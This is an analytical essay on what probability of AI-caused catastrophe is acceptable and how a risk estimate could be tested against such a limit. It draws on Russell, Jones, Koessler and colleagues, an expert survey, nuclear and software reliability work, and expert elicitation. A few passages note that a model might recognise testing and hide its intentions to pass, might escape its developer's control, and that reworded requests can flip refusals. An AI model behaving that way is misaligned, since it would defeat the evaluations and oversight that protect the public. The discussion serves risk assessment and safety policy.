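Many people have estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but few have said what likelihood would be acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's models, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. These are guesses about how dangerous AI is, which an assessor could compare with a limit but can't use as one.

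### Russell's limit on extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, initially proposed a limit without a number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as happens with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He admitted that "safe" was too ill-defined to be a requirement. As a minimum, he suggested "red lines", such as a system replicating itself or breaking into other computers. A system that crossed one would be removed from the market at once.

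By December 2025, Stuart Russell had put a figure on the acceptable chance of extinction from AI. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes his argument that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that what "the human race would accept as reasonable" was closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

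Russell took a limit for reactors and made it 10 to 100 times stricter. Both steps are questionable. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the argument with an accepted meltdown risk of 1 in a million a year, ten times Russell's figure for reactors. The NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year. Making that benchmark 10 to 100 times stricter would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's.

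It's also unclear why extinction should call for a limit only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for reactors. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a meltdown kills 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many. To keep the average number of deaths the same, the limit would have to be a million times stricter, or 1 in 10 trillion a year. Russell's figure is at least 10,000 times more permissive than that.

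Koch also reports a comparison with the risk of an asteroid strike. This offers a different justification, that people already live with a natural risk of about this size. But nobody chose to accept that risk, and an equal risk from AI would double the danger. The NRC allowed a reactor to add only 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk. The same percentage of a 1 in 100 million annual asteroid risk would be 1 in 100 billion a year.

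Russell's claim about how far AI exceeds the limit depends on an unstated time period. Both of his multiples imply that AI now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year (100,000 times 1 in 100 million, or a million times 1 in a billion). A 10% chance spread over a century comes to about the same yearly figure. If the whole 10% falls in the next ten years, the yearly chance is about 1 in 100, and AI exceeds the limit by ten times as much. AI leaders usually give their percentages without a time period.

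The limit covers only extinction. Russell also told Whitworth about smaller disasters, including a small engineered pandemic, that could kill thousands or millions of people. He has called on governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Someone assessing the virology model would need an acceptable level of risk for an attack that kills 1,000 people, which Russell's limit doesn't provide.

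### Jones: how much risk would growth be worth?

Russell's derivation leaves out what people would gain by taking the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones began with those gains in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He used his simplest model to ask how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. They can switch it off at any time, which ends the danger and leaves their income at the level it has reached.

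The answer depends on the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption, a ratio he calls v. He started it at 6, roughly what standard American valuations of a life imply. One more year of AI brings a gain proportional to the growth rate, g, and an expected loss proportional to the yearly risk, δ, times v. People should therefore continue as long as

δ × v < g

With growth at 10% and risk at 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. v rises over time because richer people have more to lose by dying and get less from each extra dollar. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

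| Coefficient | Years people run AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times the start | 2% |

These totals cover the whole period of use, whereas Russell's limit applies every year. Economists use all three coefficients, and the acceptable risk ranges from 2% to 33% depending on which is chosen. Raising the yearly danger from 1% to 2% reduces the acceptable risk to zero in every row, because people should then stop using AI when v reaches 5, and v starts at 6. If AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, people should accept more risk, since extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

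Jones calculated a break-even point under stated assumptions, and an assessor should be cautious about using it as a standard. In the model, people choose between risky growth and no growth, without the option of waiting until the same growth is safer. The model also treats humanity as one person making a gamble, although the owners of AI companies may gain far more than a farmer in Malawi who runs the same risk of dying. Still, it shows why Russell's figure and an economist's can be so far apart. A yearly risk of 1% is a million times Russell's 1 in 100 million, yet at some values of the model's coefficient it is worth taking for decades.

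### Deaths and dollars, but no odds

Companies and legislators have mostly defined how bad a catastrophe has to be, but not what probability of one is acceptable. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses as examples of a catastrophe. It counted only disasters for which a model was the direct and necessary cause. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses nearly the same figures for "severe harm". Google DeepMind's framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, puts no number on the severity or the probability.

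Statutes follow the same pattern. California's SB 53 gives numbers for the casualties and the damage but, for likelihood, specifies only that the risk be "material". The EU's AI Act requires that measures for the riskiest general-purpose models be proportionate to the risks and take account of "their severity and probability" (quoted in Koessler et al.), but it doesn't specify what probability is too high.

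A severity figure identifies the events a developer should worry about but sets no limit on their probability. Two companies could publish the same definition of a catastrophe, a thousand deaths, while one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of it each year and the other accepted at most 1 in a million.

Even the severity figures have little justification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticizes Anthropic for not rigorously justifying its figures, and asks why the line shouldn't be at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths. She worries that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its model in a lower risk class. She proposes that international groups of researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers work out the figures and publish their reasons.

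### Set a risk threshold, then decide by capability

Koessler and colleagues made the fullest case for putting probabilities into AI policy, but they didn't propose a specific one. In their sample threshold, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y for regulators to set, or for companies if regulators don't.

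They recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using the risk threshold to set them. Using invented figures for the virology model, a company might start with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Its analysts would then trace the steps of such an attack and estimate how much a model could help with each. Suppose they conclude that a model with only textbook knowledge creates a risk of 1 in a million a year, while a model that can coach a biology graduate through the laboratory work creates a risk of 1 in 1,000. The capability threshold belongs somewhere between the two, and any model that can do the coaching needs safeguards that cut the risk a hundredfold. The company can then test each new model for the coaching ability instead of estimating the risk from scratch at every release.

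The main advantage of starting with risk is that it keeps attention on harm to other people, since a capability can look alarming and do no damage. Risk thresholds also use the same units for every danger, which helps a company notice if it is being strict about biology and lax about hacking, although Koessler and colleagues concede that comparing risk estimates would achieve this without any threshold. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. A regulator who sets only the limit can also let companies find the best way to meet it, which may work better in a fast-changing field than a list of required safeguards.

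The paper's main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Another is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues accept that a limit can't cover every consequence of a model. They think the case for a limit is strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other business between the developer and the harm could be held responsible.

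A fixed limit may also tempt companies to produce low risk estimates, since they can no longer adjust the limit itself. Estimating the risk of a biological attack involves so much judgement that a company can get the answer it wants and still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack (having the idea, getting the pathogen, growing it, preparing it and releasing it) to a different assessor, so that none of them controls the total. That would help, but the company would still choose the assessors and the list of stages.

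Finally, anyone who sets a threshold has to take a position on how much a life is worth and what we owe future generations, and people disagree about both. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already take such positions implicitly with every release, which is a good argument for writing down a number, even a crude one.

Under the proposal, risk thresholds would "inform" decisions without determining them, because the estimates are so unreliable. Exceeding a threshold might mean that the company has to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could even learn that its capability threshold allows more risk than its risk threshold does, and keep it anyway because the benefits are large or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible advice for a developer but awkward for an assessor, since a company that exceeds its own risk threshold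 can give a reason and remain within the scheme.

### Three trade-offs behind any number

Whoever fills in X and Y has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, because greater benefits can justify a looser limit. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society should justify the risk of one death by looking at aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never becomes revenue for any company.

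Regulators face a similar choice about the cost of mitigation. They can loosen the limit where safety is expensive, or they can follow Britain in setting an upper limit regardless of cost and requiring further risk reduction below it as far as is reasonably practicable.

When risk is uncertain, a stricter limit is less likely to let through an unsafe model but more likely to block a safe one. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety for more serious and irreversible harms.

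Most regulators avoided this work by copying each other, and many ended up with the same limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year. Their limits on disasters differ more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. The equivalent Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations are 100,000 times stricter, at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Because AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry, Koessler and colleagues think a systematic comparison of costs and benefits may be necessary. Jones's table gives an idea of how much the result would depend on the assumptions.

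### What experts agree on

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what kinds of limits AI should have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The team invited 268 members of a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Of these 379 people, 166 (about 44%) took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

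| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should scrutinise it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| It is unclear what mitigations would be adequate | 1.13 |
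| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted a line above which risk is unacceptable, but their average answer was neutral on whether crossing it should stop a release. This is probably because they doubted the risk estimates, since they agreed fairly strongly (1.23) that reliable methods were lacking. They also preferred using risk thresholds directly in deployment decisions to using them to set capability thresholds, whereas Koessler and colleagues put more emphasis on setting capability thresholds.

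The experts did not favour any one method for choosing the number. Expert opinion, other industries' limits and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, and the experts were neutral on inferring a limit from the risks people take in everyday life, as Starr had done. They moderately supported the statement that other industries' limits may not apply to AI (0.82). Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

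Participants from private companies, which now set capability thresholds, were slightly against basing them on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other participants were moderately in favour (0.70). The most popular answer to who should decide was a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). British MPs give governments a larger role, as do Koessler and colleagues.

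Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the Koessler paper, and several of the survey's statements closely follow that paper's recommendations, so agreement with them may partly reflect how the questions were framed. The participants were mostly policy specialists, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea. They also didn't ask the experts to choose a probability, so an assessor can't take a number from the survey.

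### Stretching two borrowed limits

An assessor could extend an existing limit on industrial accidents to the larger disasters that people fear from AI. HSE's criterion is a single point, at 50 or more deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend it, the assessor has to choose how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The simplest choice is to divide the frequency by ten whenever the deaths go up tenfold, which makes a line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. Since 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01, the line is

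F = 0.01 ÷ N

The Dutch line, F = 0.001 ÷ N², has a slope of −2 and needs no further choice.

| Deaths (N or more) | British criterion, extended | Dutch line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 | 10 million |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | 1.6 in 10^23 | 80 billion |

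The ratio between the two limits is ten times the number of deaths, so for human extinction they differ by a factor of 80 billion. Almost all of that gap comes from the difference in slope. Dutch planners chose their exponent for chemical accidents, and there's no reason to expect it to be right for extinction. Even the looser limit allows only one extinction in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

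Borrowed limits are more useful for smaller disasters. The safeguards on the virology model left a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That risk exceeds both the Dutch limit and the extended British one, so an assessor who couldn't choose between them could still reject the model. But it is below 1 in 10,000, the level for outright rejection under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances. An assessor who borrows a limit should therefore try several and report which ones the model fails.

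The result also depends on whether the borrowed limit is for individual or societal risk. Extinction would kill everybody, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals its yearly probability. Britain treats an individual risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Applied to AI, that limit would permit a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year, or 8,000 deaths a year on average. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is 100 times stricter than this limit on individual risk, but 8,000 times looser than the extended British limit on societal risk.

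### One limit per model, or one for everybody

The British and Dutch limits for major accidents each apply to a single industrial site. AI has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of unit greatly affects how strict the limit is. Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and 40 models are in use. If their risks are separate and each is exactly at the limit, the total is 40 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,500 a year. If the regulator instead caps the total for all developers at 1 in 100,000 and divides it equally among the models, each gets 1 in 4 million. A limit on each release decision also adds up, since a company that releases six models a year gets the allowance six times.

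Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators of American rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. Combining the limits was easy because they knew there were three dangers. With AI, nobody knows how many models will be in use next year, or how many ways they could cause a catastrophe.

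The total risk from several models may also differ from the sum of their individual risks. If 40 models can all coach the same handful of would-be attackers, each attacker needs only one, and the total risk may be little higher than the risk from a single model. Every developer could then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing. But Kasirzadeh points out that a group of models might together exceed a catastrophic threshold that each of them stays below, for example if an attacker combines them. A limit applied to each model separately would miss this.

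A limit per model is more practical because an assessor can apply it with one company's evidence. To apply a shared limit, the assessor would need risk estimates from every other developer and a rule for dividing the limit among them, whether by company, by number of users or by what each model is good for, with a share for newcomers. But the people at risk have an interest in the total risk, and a limit per model lets that total grow with every new release. Only a government, or several governments together, could require all the developers to hand over their estimates and then divide a shared limit among them.

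## Testing a risk estimate against a limit

Suppose an assessor provisionally adopts a limit for the virology model: the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. Counting past attacks won't give an estimate precise enough to test against this limit. Thirty years without such an attack would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance above about 1 in 10, which is 10,000 times the limit. The assessor has to build the estimate from smaller pieces that people can measure, or at least guess sensibly. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did it for American reactors.

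### From a list of scenarios to one figure

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have adapted the method to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often somebody starts a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm it then does. For the virology model, an analyst would go through these steps:

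1. List the routes to harm, sorted by who attacks, whom they attack and how.
2. Break each route into events that must all happen.
3. Give each event a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each route, and add up the routes.
5. Put a range around every figure and work out the range for the total.
6. Compare the result with the limit.

Take one route, with invented figures. Somebody attempts an attack once every two years on average. They have a 5% chance of getting the instructions past the filter, then a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work, then a 2% chance of releasing the pathogen well enough to kill 1,000 people. The yearly risk is

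0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000, five times the limit.

The total covers only the routes the analyst thought of. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a thief copies the model and passes it to the same attackers, who can then use it without the filter. The unfiltered model carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, so theft adds 1 in 100,000, which equals the entire limit. An analyst who forgot about theft could report that the risk was well below the limit.

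The ranges matter as much as the central figure. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of the four figures is right to within a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the product runs from a ninth of the central figure to nine times it, or about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 2,200. If the errors all go the same way, perhaps because one expert was too optimistic about everything, the factor can be 81 instead of nine, which gives a range from about 1 in 1.6 million to 1 in 250, and the limit falls inside both ranges.

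### What testing can show

Testing can replace some of the guesses. If a filter fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean result at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

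Breaking a risk into steps makes this easier. If the other figures are right, the virology model would meet its limit if only 1% of attackers got past the filter, and 300 trials with no successful attack would be enough to show that. But each trial has to represent a whole attack, in which a skilled and patient person spends weeks trying every trick they can think of, so 300 single requests would show much less.

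The method does not work when a system's failure is itself the catastrophe, with no later steps to reduce the risk. Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began letting software fly planes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy fail, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

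Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Using the record of a real program, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If two safeguards each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and they fail independently, together they miss only 1 in 10,000. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An AI developer who puts a filter behind a model's own refusals may have the same problem, since a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past a filter trained on similar examples.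 Experiments can expose this dependence when failures are common, but when failures are extremely rare, nobody can run a test long enough to show that the safeguards are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after software runs without failure. For a tester with no prior opinion about the software, the chance that it survives another t hours after T hours without failure is T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, so even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

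A good track record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a developer's last n products were all reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product won't be reliable enough. They attributed this to a lack of evidence, which better statistics couldn't make up for. At the time, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

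### Why tests of AI models show less

The 3/n rule requires trials that are independent and resemble real use, and tests of AI models usually meet neither condition. A program can turn 300 dangerous requests into three million by changing a few words in each, but the result is closer to 300 trials than to three million. Failures also cluster, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and post it online for others.

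Real attackers look for the gaps that testers missed, and a small change in wording can be enough to find one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A clean result on one set of phrasings is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse an attacker who words the request differently.

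A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Three million trials without misbehaviour would then put a tight bound on how often it misbehaves in tests, but not in use. This is especially serious for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because a model hiding its intentions would have a reason to pass the tests.

Computing power has made bulk testing much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers could simulate very long tests, but that this made other doubts more important, such as whether they could trust the testing equipment and the means of judging the answers. AI developers often use a second model to judge the answers. If that model can't recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, it will report no failures of that kind, however many trials the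 developer runs.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer might still produce a calculation that puts the risk far below any limit. The calculation could be mistaken, though, and for very small risks that possibility can matter more than the number it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

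P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety calculation can supply only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but arguments of this quality are wrong once in 1,000 times, and there is a 1% chance of catastrophe if this one is wrong. The chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe follows is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total risk is at least that high, even if the developer's own figure is one in a trillion.

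An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

Their main example comes from physics. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists put the chance that it would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument for that figure had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

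The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the gap turned out to be harmless. The physicists were lucky, because they hadn't known about the gap when they switched the collider on.

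Doubt about an argument for a moderate risk estimate could just as well mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the risk can't be much lower and could be far higher. One objection to this reasoning is that it would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. That reply doesn't apply to AI, because people have described plausible ways for AI to cause a disaster.

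The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. An assessor could choose 1% or one in a million, and the verdict could depend on that choice. The formula is more useful for showing what a developer must defend. Suppose a developer's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. To meet Russell's limit on extinction of 1 in 100 million a year, the developer would have to show that the chance of extinction was below 1 in 100,000 even if the argument was wrong.

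The correction hardly changes the virology model's estimate. Adding 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 gives about 1 in 17,000. The correction becomes important when someone claims an extremely small risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a figure like that.

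A developer can lower the chance of error by using separate arguments that don't share assumptions. Mangano and a colleague argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. They added that if the black holes didn't evaporate, they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If both of these arguments were wrong, they argued, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the danger to be real.

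### Asking experts for the probabilities

When nobody can run a test, analysts ask experts for estimates. The most detailed attempt to do this for AI so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack, first with little or no use of AI. It then estimates how these figures would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve hacking problems of a given difficulty, taken from two standard tests.

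They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part studied one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For each figure, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again. This one scenario required about 50 estimates per expert in each round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. A computer simulation then combined the answers. Each run used figures from only one expert, so that an expert's pessimism about one step wasn't averaged out by other experts' figures for the next.

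The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the estimates fell in the other two. The simulated experts said that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. However, part of the apparent fall in risk came from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the ones for attacks without AI, and this alone lowered the averages.

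The human experts also disagreed widely with the simulated ones. In the scenario that both groups studied, the humans expected AI to raise the total risk by much more, in some cases over ten times as much. The groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. Most of the disagreement was over quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. One human expert, apparently overlooking the starting point, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it. A few very high guesses also pulled the humans' average risk above the middle half of their answers.

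Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their model's exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for finding out why people disagree. If two assessors' estimates of ransomware risk differ tenfold, they can use it to see whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the chance of breaking in, and then look for evidence on that.

The risk from hacking is also easier to estimate than the risk from biological attacks, because hacking happens every day and victims report some of it. Several researchers have still made estimates for biological attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti and Halstead asked how much AI would raise the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic if it enabled many more science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Wisakanto and colleagues, whom Murray and colleagues also discuss, place each risk in a broad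 band, which can cover a tenfold range or more, instead of giving a precise figure. A broad band better reflects how uncertain the evidence is, but it is also more likely to include the limit, and then it can't show whether the risk is above or below it.

Forecasters disagree most about the largest disasters. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. But both figures are far above Russell's limit. Even 0.38% spread over 78 years is about 1 in 20,000 a year. An assessor who adopted that limit could therefore conclude that the risk from AI as a whole exceeds it without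 deciding which group was right, provided that either group's guess deserves any weight.

Nuclear engineers had better data than this and were still overconfident. In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the NRC. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because of thin data and poor statistics. It still thought well of the method and wanted the NRC to use it more to find the weak points in reactors. AI assessors could likewise use a risk model to find which safeguard matters most well before they trust its estimate of the total risk.

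### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to separate the choice of a limit from the measurement. Under their proposal, a public authority would first fix an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. A tester would then check the system without looking inside it:

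1. Take a picture that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, adjusting the scale if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the limit.

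The curve lets the tester estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if it holds far beyond the data. Even then, the margin in the last step requires a huge number of tests, as the 3/n rule does. For the brake, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. To get a margin as small as one in a billion with 99% confidence, the tester would need more than two billion billion pictures, which would take over 70,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and do not certify a real one.

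Language models are even harder to assess this way, because when testers add typing errors to a sentence, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the guarantee then no longer applies. In one experiment, the method's estimate was still only 0.17 percentage points from the true value. That accuracy is impressive for everyday purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

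The certificate also excludes the main catastrophic risks from frontier models. Levy and Perl say it doesn't cover malicious attacks, which rules out the virology model and most hacking. It doesn't cover conditions outside the range the authority chose either, and a model that escaped its developer's control would almost certainly be acting in conditions nobody had listed. Even for ordinary errors, the method measures wrong answers, and somebody would still have to work out how many of them lead to deaths. The method could suit an AI system with a narrow job, such as reading the gauges in a chemical plant, if the public accepted a less demanding limit than aviation's.

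The political part of Levy and Perl's proposal could work without the statistics. They want an authority to consult the public on a risk limit and record its reasons, and testing can't begin until the authority has published that limit.

### When the range includes the limit

The verdict is easy if the whole range lies on one side of the limit, but for AI the range will often include the limit. Suppose the virology company installs a better filter that only 0.5% of attackers get past. The central estimate falls to 1 in 200,000 a year, half the limit. But if the four figures are as uncertain as before, with unrelated errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the verdict depends on which summary of the range the assessor uses.

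| Figure compared with the limit of 1 in 100,000 | Yearly risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the risk is equally likely to be above or below it) | 1 in 200,000 | Pass |
| Average | 1 in 82,000 | Fail |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 22,000 | Fail |

The average is higher than the median because the worst possibilities are much worse than the rest. An assessor who wants to limit expected deaths should use the average. One who thinks the developer should have to prove that its model is safe enough would use the upper bound, and would sometimes block models that are safe enough. Whoever sets the limit should choose which figure to use at the same time, before anyone has seen an estimate, because that choice determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty.

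Littlewood and Strigini described three ways to proceed when nobody can show that software meets its requirement: use it with limited confidence, don't use it, or relax the requirement, at least at first. They wanted anyone who relaxed a requirement to admit that this was a political decision about acceptable risk, and not to stretch the technical evidence to fit. An assessor of AI risk has similar options.

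The strictest option is to rule that the developer has not shown its safeguards to be adequate. The assessor should make clear that this is different from finding them inadequate, since the developer may be able to fix the problem with better evidence. Under a very strict limit, however, no developer could produce enough evidence, and the ruling would amount to a ban.

The assessor could instead approve a narrower release. If the company offered the virology model only to laboratories it had checked, fewer attackers would have access, and the whole range of estimated risk might fall below the limit. The approval could expire after six months, by which time the company would have records of real attempts to misuse the model. Restricting release works for risks that grow with access, but it does less about the risk of a model escaping from the company's own computers, because that risk begins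 before release.

Another option is to report the odds without giving a verdict. In the example, there is about a 30% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. A government could decide whether to accept that chance, or the company could if no government does.

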